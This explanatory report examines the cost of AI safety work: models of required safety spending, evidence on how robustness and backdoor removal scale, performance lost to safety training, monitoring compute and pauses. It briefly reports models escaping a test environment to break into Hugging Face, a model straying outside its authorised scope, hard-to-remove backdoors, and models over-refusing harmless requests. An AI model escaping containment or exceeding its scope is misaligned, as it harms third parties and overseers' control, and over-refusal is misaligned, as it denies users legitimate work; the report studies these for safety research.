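At the start of year 1, the average tax is 49%. A developer who applied that rate to the coming year's capability budget would spend 12.3 on safety, less than half of what the curve requires. In year 3, a developer who applied the 102% average from the end of year 2 would spend too much, 102 when 62 is enough.

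A developer could avoid paying the 132% rate by spending 102% on safety from the beginning. It would then have a surplus at every point before C = 100 and exactly meet the requirement there. Small capability budgets in the early years would limit how much it needed to save. But early spending would achieve little if, as Cotton-Barratt warns, some safety work has to wait for more capable systems.

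### What the squares do

The peak depends on the squares in the research bill. Replacing them with first powers gives

S(C) = R·C/(C + C₀) + a·C,

and the tax becomes R/(C + C₀) + a. With the same parameters, the required tax starts at 202%, falls to 184% at C = 10 and to 102% at C = 100, and never rises. This curve is an odd description of a dangerous technology, since the tax is highest when the technology can do nothing.

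For a general exponent k, the research bill is R·C^k/(C^k + C₀^k). At low capability, this is close to R·(C/C₀)^k, so the research part of the tax is close to proportional to C^(k − 1) and rises at first only if k is greater than 1. In that case, it peaks at C = C₀·(k − 1)^(1/k), which is about 12 for k = 1.1 and about 126 for k = 3.

The exponent k plays the same role as θβ/α in the power-law version, so k = 2 corresponds to θ = 2 when α and β are equal. The invented curve therefore begins like the steepest column of the first table, behaves for a while like the once-and-done case of θ = 0, and ends with a constant tax, like θ = 1. The tax peaks only if early capability gains make safety more than proportionally harder.

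### What early data could and couldn't reveal

Researchers can estimate some of these parameters experimentally. They can estimate β by training models with different amounts of compute, and α by varying the safety effort on one model. They can predict the direction of the tax without knowing θ separately, because if they hold a safety target fixed and measure the safety compute that models of different sizes need, the slope of the result is θβ/α. A developer could estimate the running cost a from its own accounts if it decided which spending counts.

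The research bill is much harder to estimate. While C is far below C₀, the bill is approximately (R/C₀²)·C², so early data can be used to estimate the ratio R/C₀² but not R or C₀ separately. The ratio is 0.02 in the original example, and also in a harder problem with R = 20,000 and C₀ = 1,000. At C = 10, the required tax is 21.8% in the original example and 22.0% in the harder problem, a difference too small for any realistic accounting to detect. Even at C = 30, the taxes are 57% and 62%, yet they peak at 102% and 1,002%. A developer that has kept up with its safety work so far may therefore be unable to tell from its spending whether the peak is near or is ten times as high and ten times as far away.

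### Evidence that safety scales as a power of compute

Jensen and colleagues chose a power law for performance because many experiments have found that neural networks improve this way. They assume that safety follows a similar law, though they acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales. They cite results on some AI safety benchmarks, but at least one of these relates safety to a model's parameter count, which is only correlated with compute.

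Attacks on language models give more direct evidence on the odds formula. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models as classifiers, for example to recognise spam, then searched for short strings of text that would make them answer wrongly. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the attack's odds of success against the logarithm of compute. This models the odds as a power of compute, as in the formula for s, except that the compute is the attacker's. Success rose smoothly with attack compute, but the slopes varied by task and model.

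Howe and colleagues also trained the classifiers on successful attacks (adversarial training). On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But doubling both sides' compute favoured the attacker at every model size studied. The formula for s has no term for the attacker's compute. If it had one, the required safety compute could rise even while the developer's own system stayed the same. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and the researchers think that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if that trend continues.

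*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reanalyses these data and provides the closest thing to a measurement of θβ/α. It estimates how much adversarial-training compute spam classifiers from the Pythia family need before attacks succeed at most 10% of the time. Across eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed grows as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to model size and 0.60 is an estimate of θβ/α. Because the exponent is below 1, the adversarial training needed falls as a share of training compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. If α and β were both 0.5, θ would be 0.6.

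That is a falling tax, but for a very narrow task. The smaller models also trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have increased the training they needed and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest sizes, which shared one recipe, give an exponent of 0.25, with an interval from below zero to 0.87. No model reached the target with adversarial training based on a weaker attack, so that method has no exponent.

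A second experiment in the same paper used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured the compute needed to correct particular faults with a small add-on to each model. The exponent was −0.05 for choosing false answers and 0.48 for stating risky dispositions, such as a wish for power. For sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view), it was 0.89, with too much uncertainty to tell whether it is above or below 1. When the fit includes only models with at least 7 billion parameters, the first two exponents rise to 0.63 and 0.59, and curved fits put their local slopes at 72 billion near 1, with wide intervals. A power law with a constant exponent is therefore a doubtful summary even within the range of the data, and the rise is in the direction the theorem about sums predicts.

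The experiment counts only the compute used to correct faults the researchers already knew about. It leaves out the work of finding faults, which is most of what the research bill is meant to cover. In a test with a planted backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off), 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour at every model size when the defender knew the trigger. When the defender didn't know it, 4,096 examples failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five sizes.

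Evidence on α, the return to extra safety compute, is inconsistent. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 image classifiers to resist small, deliberate changes to pictures. The best accuracy under attack fit a power of training compute reasonably well, but the exponent was only 0.01. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. In terms of odds, that corresponds to an α of roughly 0.025. The comparison is loose, because their compute covers the whole training of a classifier and not a separate safety budget, but it shows that a power law can hold even when large increases in compute add very little safety.

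Letting a model reason for longer before it answers seems to work much better in some cases. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The share of successful attacks often fell towards zero as reasoning increased, as the odds formula implies for large Xs, though the researchers report important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra inference-time compute helps most when a model is already robust. If so, α varies with the safety work developers have already done, and the first units of effort may achieve less than later ones.

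Some safety methods also approach a limit, which a power law doesn't have. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied small classifiers that monitor a language model by reading its internal activity. It measured their error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The error fell towards a floor as labelled examples were added. The fraction of that fall reached with D labels followed a curve of the form D/(D + D₀), where D₀ is the number of labels needed to get halfway. This is the same first-power shape as the research bill, but it describes how much safety the effort produces rather than how much effort capability requires.

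The error floor falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.22 for the Qwen2.5 family on a test of telling true statements from false ones. The fitted formula implies that a probe needs about 8,600 labels to reach an error of 0.15 on the 7-billion-parameter model, and about 1,500 on the 72-billion-parameter model. To reach an error of 0.08, a probe on the larger model needs about 7,800 labels. No number of labels is enough on the smaller model, because its floor is about 0.10. These figures are rough, since the formula's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by about 0.03. But where such a floor exists, the tax required to meet a target below it is infinite until someone finds a different method or, in this case, builds a larger model.

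## What current AI systems and their developers pay

Leike divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development cost and delay. The published measurements fit this division but cover the three parts very unevenly. Results on lost performance are plentiful because anyone with an openly available model can test it before and after safety training. Developers have disclosed the running costs of only a few safeguards and have said even less about staff and delays.

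### Performance lost

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the alignment tax to Askell and colleagues (2021), who raised the possibility that safety-trained models are weaker than raw ones. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes the InstructGPT team's findings on standard language tests (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) as "minimal regressions".

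Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the losses more systematically. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tested was averaging the weights of the models from before and after this training.

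Models that reason before they answer can lose far more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned all of its weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, using two datasets. Each DirectRefusal response is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain responses contain long chains of reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and doctoral-level science questions (GPQA), and counted how often they gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts.

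| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had raised the average score by 22.6 points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9, leaving the model worse at reasoning than the one it was built from. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7.1 points but left almost a third of the answers harmful. The AIME column is the least reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there represents just three problems.

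The results were mixed when Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two more models with the same base, though they say the trade-off persists. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A performance loss is therefore evidence of a trade-off only if the study also shows a safety gain.

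In the same experiment, the size of the safety tax depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight H200 chips, and training on SafeChain took about fifteen. Both safety taxes are close to zero when measured in computing power, but training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's average score by almost half.

Training every weight only on refusals is a crude method, and gentler ones do much better. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The training data was 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), each with a safe response. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on one jailbreak test, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge,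 and MATH-500.

| Model | Added safety training | Successful attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | All weights | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | All weights | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70% | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | All weights | 0.00% | 6.3 | 0.4 |
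| | LoRA | 7.15% | 53.4 | 12.6 |

With LoRA, Qwen and Llama lost less than 2% of their score on every test, including conversation and coding. Mistral lost about 6% of its MMLU score and 5% of its conversation score. More attacks succeeded after LoRA than after full training, most clearly on Qwen and Mistral, so LoRA's smaller losses came partly from providing less safety.

The MMLU scores of 9.3 and 6.3 can't simply reflect lost knowledge, because random guessing on a four-option test would score about 25. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. A developer would need to distinguish lost knowledge from excessive refusal, because a model that refuses too much may still have all of its abilities.

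Developers usually have to repeat this work as people discover new attacks. To simulate this, Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on them one after another. With LoRA, the attack success rate on Qwen fell from 40% to 33%, then 22%, then 15%, while its MMLU score fell by less than 1% in total. On Llama, LoRA lowered the MMLU score by 1.4% over the three rounds. A rival method that trained all the weights lowered it by 18%, with nearly all of the drop in the last round.

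*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) applied the technique to reasoning models and also found a small remaining loss, mostly in a 14-billion-parameter model on competition maths and coding. Other remedies protect particular weights or change the training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for verifiable results, and aims to preserve all of the model's general ability.

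A small average loss can hide a large loss on one task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then tested it on three tasks. The model could still extract information from text and lost 3.5 points on producing structured data, but its ability to route requests collapsed. Routing came out worst in all eight repetitions of the experiment. Including a task in the training data didn't reliably protect it. Structured output got worse despite 171 relevant pairs, while extraction survived without any examples in the data.

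The safety tax also includes refusals of legitimate work, which tests of reasoning don't measure. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models biological sequences to screen, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6% respectively. The confidence intervals for the two toxin rates overlap, so Opus may have been just as cautious about toxins while refusing far less legitimate work. Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence and flagged almost none, so it didn't obstruct its users' work but gave them no protection. An evaluator who scores only the questions a model answers will miss these refusals.

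### A geometric account of the loss

Several remedies aim to limit safety training to changes that don't affect capability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tracks a proxy for general ability during training and restricts each update to changes that should, to a first approximation, leave that proxy intact. Young has proposed a theory of when such a separation is possible and how much capability is lost when it isn't.

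Each layer of a language model represents the text as a list of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space. Training the model shifts this point. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, v*, and that each capability has its own direction, c. The part of the shift along v* is the safety gain, ΔS, and the part along c is the change in capability, ΔC. The total shift can't exceed a budget B, because alignment methods usually penalise large departures from the original model.

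For one capability at an angle α to safety, the most safety that training can gain for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC·cos α + sin α·√(B² − ΔC²).

Young defines the tax rate as

τ = ‖P_C v*‖²,

where P_C v* is the projection of the safety direction onto the capability subspace (the space that all the capability directions span together). The projection is like a shadow, and τ is the square of its length. With one capability, τ = cos²α. At τ = 0, safety is at right angles to every capability, and training can improve it without affecting them. At τ = 1, training can't change safety without changing some capability. In general, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B·√(1 − τ).

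Suppose B = 1 and α is 120°, so τ = 0.25. Pushing straight towards safety gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.5 of capability. A developer who accepts no capability loss can still gain 0.87 units of safety, and one who accepts a loss of 0.2 can gain 0.95. In this example, developers can avoid most of the capability loss by giving up a little safety, which would explain why careful methods do so much better than crude ones. At τ = 0.9, holding capability fixed would leave less than a third of the possible safety gain.

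The tax rate τ doesn't show whether a push towards safety raises or lowers capability, because squaring removes the sign. A high τ shows only that the two are entangled. At an angle of 60°, τ is again 0.25, but now a straight push towards safety *raises* capability by 0.5. Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but by the paper's own definitions safety and capability rise together at that angle, and the worst conflict is at 180°. The tax rate is also not a ratio of spending, so a τ of 25% can't be compared with a 25% safety tax on a budget.

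#### What larger models might change

Young expects part of the overlap to shrink as models grow. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features end up sharing space. If these accidental overlaps are random, then approximately

τ = τ₀ + m′/d,

where m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only by accident. The term τ₀ is the irreducible part, which comes from the tasks themselves. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which includes knowledge that could help someone make dangerous compounds.

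With invented values of τ₀ = 5% and m′ = 410, a model with 4,096 dimensions has a tax rate of about 15%. At 16,384 dimensions, the rate falls to 7.5%, and further growth brings it closer to 5%. But the rate falls only if m′ grows more slowly than d. If a model with four times the dimensions also has four times as many capabilities of this kind, the accidental part stays at 10%.

Researchers could test the theory by taking a family of models of different sizes, estimating the safety direction and the direction for each task, and plotting each task's tax rate against d. A rate that keeps falling as d grows would indicate accidental overlap, while one that levels off would indicate a lasting trade-off. Researchers could also measure the directions before safety training and check whether they predict which tasks the models get worse at. Young leaves the experiment to future work.

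For now, the evidence that Young cites is weaker than it looks. Young estimates that a rank-8 LoRA add-on in a 4,096-dimensional model should disturb each capability by about 0.2%, and calls this consistent with losses "within 1%" in Mou and colleagues' study. But several losses in that study exceed 1%, including those of 5% and 6% on Mistral, and the 0.2% refers to the geometry of a vector, not a test score. Young also credits Huang and colleagues with showing that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but their capability tests covered only reasoning. Young acknowledges that these connections are retrospective and that other theories would fit them too.

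The whole theory depends on the linearity assumption, that straight directions capture safety and capability well enough. Researchers have found such a direction for refusal, but finer judgements, such as whether someone is asking a chemistry question for homework or to plan a synthesis, may need a more complicated representation. The analysis also covers only small changes to a model and only its average behaviour. Young expects the safety tax to be higher for protection against deliberate attacks.

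### Compute added

Some safeguards leave the model unchanged and add a second system to monitor it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They judged the system practical to deploy, but the paper on its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), says the added compute and refusals limited the first version's viability.

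Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version adds about 1% to compute. An intermediate design, which read each answer together with its question, had increased compute by 50%. Anthropic then added a first check that needs very little compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Only conversations that this check flags as suspicious go to the more compute-intensive classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the final system adds a fortieth as much compute as the intermediate one. In a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

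This is the clearest measured case of research reducing the running cost of a safeguard. In the previous section's illustrative formula, it would lower the running cost *a* for this one danger from about 0.24 to 0.01. Some of that fall may come from the comparison, because the 1% is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that costs more to run. The fortyfold reduction should be less affected by the choice of model. Anthropic hasn't published what the research cost, but testers alone spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version of the first system and more than 1,700 on the second.

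The total compute needed for safety may not fall when a safeguard against one danger becomes more efficient. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) put the compute needed for a new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors. Like Anthropic's system, it uses lightweight detectors that read the model's internal activity at every step and pass concerns to investigators that need more compute. But its task is larger, because it looks for unauthorised access, data theft and sabotage in long sequences of actions by AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks on their own.

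The 20% overhead applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. This includes all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model, and any use of tools by its newer model, Astra. If such work hypothetically took 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI says the percentage varies a lot between workloads. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company won't bill customers for the monitoring.

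### Shares of compute and staff

Anthropic has published a figure closer to a safety tax in the full sense. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories disclose how they divide their compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. If all the other compute counts as capability work, these shares correspond to safety taxes of 6.4% and 13.6%.

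It is unclear what the 6% includes. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same range as compute for safety monitoring, which is narrower than safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on people than on machines. The figure also covers only one week, so it can't show a trend.

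An outside audit might not be precise enough to verify the share of compute that a company says it spends on safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their workloads and publish how much compute goes to capabilities. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is tolerable for checking a capability share of 66%, as in one of their illustrations, but it would be as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reports.

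Even a small percentage can be a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending is quadrupling each year. The 6% applies only to the part used for research and development, which Epoch doesn't separate out. If half went to research and development, safety would receive about $300 million of compute that quarter, and that amount would have to quadruple every year to keep the tax constant.

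The public figures on safety staff come from outside the companies. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to count safety staff from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and similar sources. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of her column, reports 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Anthropic accounted for 119 of the 373.

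This is a rough estimate, with errors in both directions. Glass.ai counted some people on temporary contracts and some participants in bug bounties, but it probably missed employees whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low and declined to provide their own. The total of 11,000 includes people in sales and administration, so safety staff would make up a larger fraction of technical staff.

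Monitoring AI agents seems to take few people so far. Mint reports that Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform, and its software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of these reach a human. The cost of this monitoring is therefore mostly compute, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for it in the reported results.

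### Delay

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed its work for safety reasons and described the delays publicly. In July, it reported that it had restored limited access to an internal model built for long tasks, after failures that led it to add new evaluations and monitoring. The larger interruption came after OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment that month and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code.

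Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these workloads one by one. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. By then it had a second reason for caution, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it defines as critical in its safety framework.

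OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, but other work took longer to recover. When OpenAI announced the pause, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems. Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, said in August, "We are very far from everything running back to normal," according to Forkast.

OpenAI's two-week pause took up about 4% of a year, or 15% of the three months that OpenAI needed to align a model when Leike wrote. These percentages can overstate the loss, because OpenAI kept part of its staff and compute productive by strengthening and testing its research systems and running smaller experiments while the largest run waited. They can also understate it, because some workloads stayed offline for longer than two weeks. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no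 amount. The loss also depends on whether rivals slow down at the same time.

Constantin reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. By the end of that month, Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A shelved release could be a far longer delay than a two-week pause, but no one can know how long until OpenAI releases the model or abandons it.

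### Why these figures don't give the required tax

All of these measurements record the safety tax at today's level of capability. Turning one into a point on a safety tax function requires showing that a tax of that size was enough to keep risk within a stated tolerance. Benchmark studies can't show this for catastrophic risks, because they mostly test ordinary misbehaviour. For example, one of the harmful prompts that Huang and colleagues print is a request for a Spanish swear word. A model that refuses nearly all such requests may still be dangerous when it has access to a computer network.

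A low measured tax can also mean that the safety target was easy. In an experiment in *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), a model trained without the part of the training that deals with its reasoning had unsafe content in 50% of its written reasoning on one test. A developer who checked only the final answers would miss this. The full method reportedly preserves general reasoning performance, so requiring safe reasoning as well as safe answers may add little to the tax here, but a developer can't know that without testing.

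The measurements also don't show how much safety work a much more capable model would need for the same level of risk. Huang and colleagues tested three models of the same size, and Mou and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The laboratories have published isolated figures for particular weeks and systems.

A company can do too little safety work without its spending figures showing it, as happened at OpenAI. Before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest, and did not monitor some other uses of tools. It extended the monitoring only after the breach, accepting an overhead of about 20% on the work it covered. By its own revised standard, OpenAI had previously monitored too little of its work.

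## Adding time: capability, safety knowledge and hazard

The ratio of safety spending to capability spending leaves out both the serial time that some safety work needs and how long dangerous systems are running. Suppose two developers each spend 1,000 on capability and 100 on safety, one over three years and the other over six months. Both have a safety tax of 10%, but the slower developer has had six times as long to learn how to make its systems safe, which lowers risk, and has also run systems that might fail for six times as long, which raises it.

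Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that weighs these effects against each other. Gan applies it to competing laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), and uses it in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) to ask who should give up the compute that safety research needs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Agreements Have a Clock*, mentioned earlier, are also by Gan and use the same equations.

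The model covers a takeoff period between two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The period begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model tracks capability with an index, F, which equals 0 for the Automated Coder and 1 for top-expert-dominating AI. In the baseline, a developer working at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, on the way. Both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements.

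### Compute and capability

The developer's total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so it grows eightfold over the 18 months. A share x goes to capability research, a share s to safety research, and the rest to customers. At full speed these shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, so the safety tax is 5/50, or 10%. If compute for customers also counted as capability effort, as it does in Cotton-Barratt's cumulative totals, the tax would be 5/95, or 5.3%.

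Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε.

Here xK is the compute that goes to capability research, and ε sets how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan assumes ε is 0.5, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. φ(F) represents AI's own contribution to research. In the baseline, with the same compute, it makes research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Compute growth multiplies the speed by a further √8, so capability rises about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The developer takes 15 months to reach F = 0.5 and three more to reach F = 1.

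Suppose the developer halves its research share to 25%. One might expect the takeoff period to double to 36 months, but in the model it lasts only 22.1. Dividing the equation by φ(F) shows why. The left side then depends only on which capability levels the developer has crossed, and the right side only on research compute. Every route from 0 to 1 therefore needs the same accumulated total of (xK)^ε. Since K doubles every six months and ε is 0.5, (xK)^ε doubles every twelve, and its total by month t is proportional to

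√x·(2^(t/12) − 1).

At full speed, the bracket reaches 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 after 18 months. With half the research share, √x is smaller by a factor of √2, so the bracket has to reach 1.83 × √2 = 2.59. That happens when 2^(t/12) = 3.59, at month 22.1.

The delay is short for two reasons. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so halving the compute slows research by only 29%, which alone would stretch 18 months to 25.5. The slower developer also has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage, which shortens the delay by 3.4 months. The tenfold speed-up from better AI does not change this calculation, because it applies at the same capability levels on both routes.

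A long delay therefore requires a drastic cut in capability research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adding 12 months means cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7%.

### Safety knowledge

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, Q, which starts at zero and grows at the rate

dQ/dt = σ(F)·y(s).

The safety yield, σ, is the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5% of compute. It could vary with capability, but the baseline holds it at 0.086. The multiplier y(s) adjusts for the share of compute that safety receives:

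y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5·√(s/5%).

Safety knowledge, Q, multiplies the hazard by e^(−Q). A month of safety research at the usual share adds 0.086 to Q, which removes 8.3% of every later hazard. A year adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03, and e^(−1.03) is about 0.36. If a future system would have had a hazard of 10% a month, a year of safety research beforehand reduces that to 3.6% a month, and a second year reduces it to about 1.3%.

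The figure of 0.36 comes almost directly from another judgement. The AI Futures Project estimated that a regime in which outside assessors judge each company's risk, and the government caps it, would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder, with safety research continuing and compute held constant. The two probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. Gan chose a yield of 0.086 to reproduce the 40%. At that yield, a year of knowledge lowers the hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and running the existing system during the pause adds 0.018, which gives 0.511.

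The formula for y(s) also assumes that a developer that puts no compute into safety still learns half as fast as one that puts in 10%, since the multiplier is 0.5 at s = 0. Gan suggests that such a developer could learn by studying its deployed models. Putting all compute into safety raises the multiplier to only 2.74.

The formula also uses safety's share of compute rather than the amount, so a developer with eight times as much compute learns no faster if that share stays at 5%. This is a strong version of Yudkowsky's point about serial time, since no growth in resources can substitute for time. It is probably too strong for safety work that consists largely of experiments, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a variant in which the half of learning that uses compute grows with the amount of compute.

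### Two kinds of hazard

The last equation gives the rate at which catastrophe occurs:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−Q).

The state hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of having systems at capability F. The longer a model with goals its developers did not intend runs, the more chances it has to act on them. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained. It arises because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained, stronger model. Multiplying k(F) by dF/dt gives a rate per month. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Gan assumes that each hazard makes up half of the total at full speed, and that most of the total over the period comes late.

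Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A constant hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%.

Slowing down affects the two hazards differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer at full speed crosses some stretch of capability in one month. Having systems at that level adds a state hazard of 0.02 a month, and crossing the stretch adds a step hazard of 0.02 in total, so H rises by 0.04. At half speed the crossing takes two months, so the state hazard adds 0.04. The step hazard still adds 0.02, and H rises by 0.06. The total for the stretch has risen by half, although the hazard *per month* has fallen from 0.04 to 0.03, which a regulator might mistake for progress.

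This example leaves out what safety researchers learn in the extra month, which lowers every later hazard by 8.3%. If the remaining hazard is 1.0, that knowledge reduces it by about 0.083, far more than the 0.02 that the extra exposure adds. If the remaining hazard is only 0.1, the reduction is less than 0.01, so the slowdown increases the total hazard.

### Different risks at the same tax

The equations show how much a safety tax leaves out. Gan reports the table's probabilities of 75%, 66% and 40%. The 65% and 29% come from putting the other shares into the same equations.

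| Capability research | Safety research | Safety tax | Takeoff period | Final Q | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 18 months | 1.55 | 75% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 18 months | 1.87 | 65% |
| 25% | 5% | 20% | 22 months | 1.90 | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 18 months | 3.23 | 29% |
| 5% | 5% | 100% | 33 months | 2.85 | 40% |

A developer can double its safety tax to 20% either by moving compute from customers to safety, or by moving compute from capability research to customers and leaving safety compute unchanged. Both options reduce risk by almost the same amount. With the second, the developer advances more slowly and has a little more safety knowledge at every capability level above zero, but its risk is slightly higher because it also stays longer at each level.

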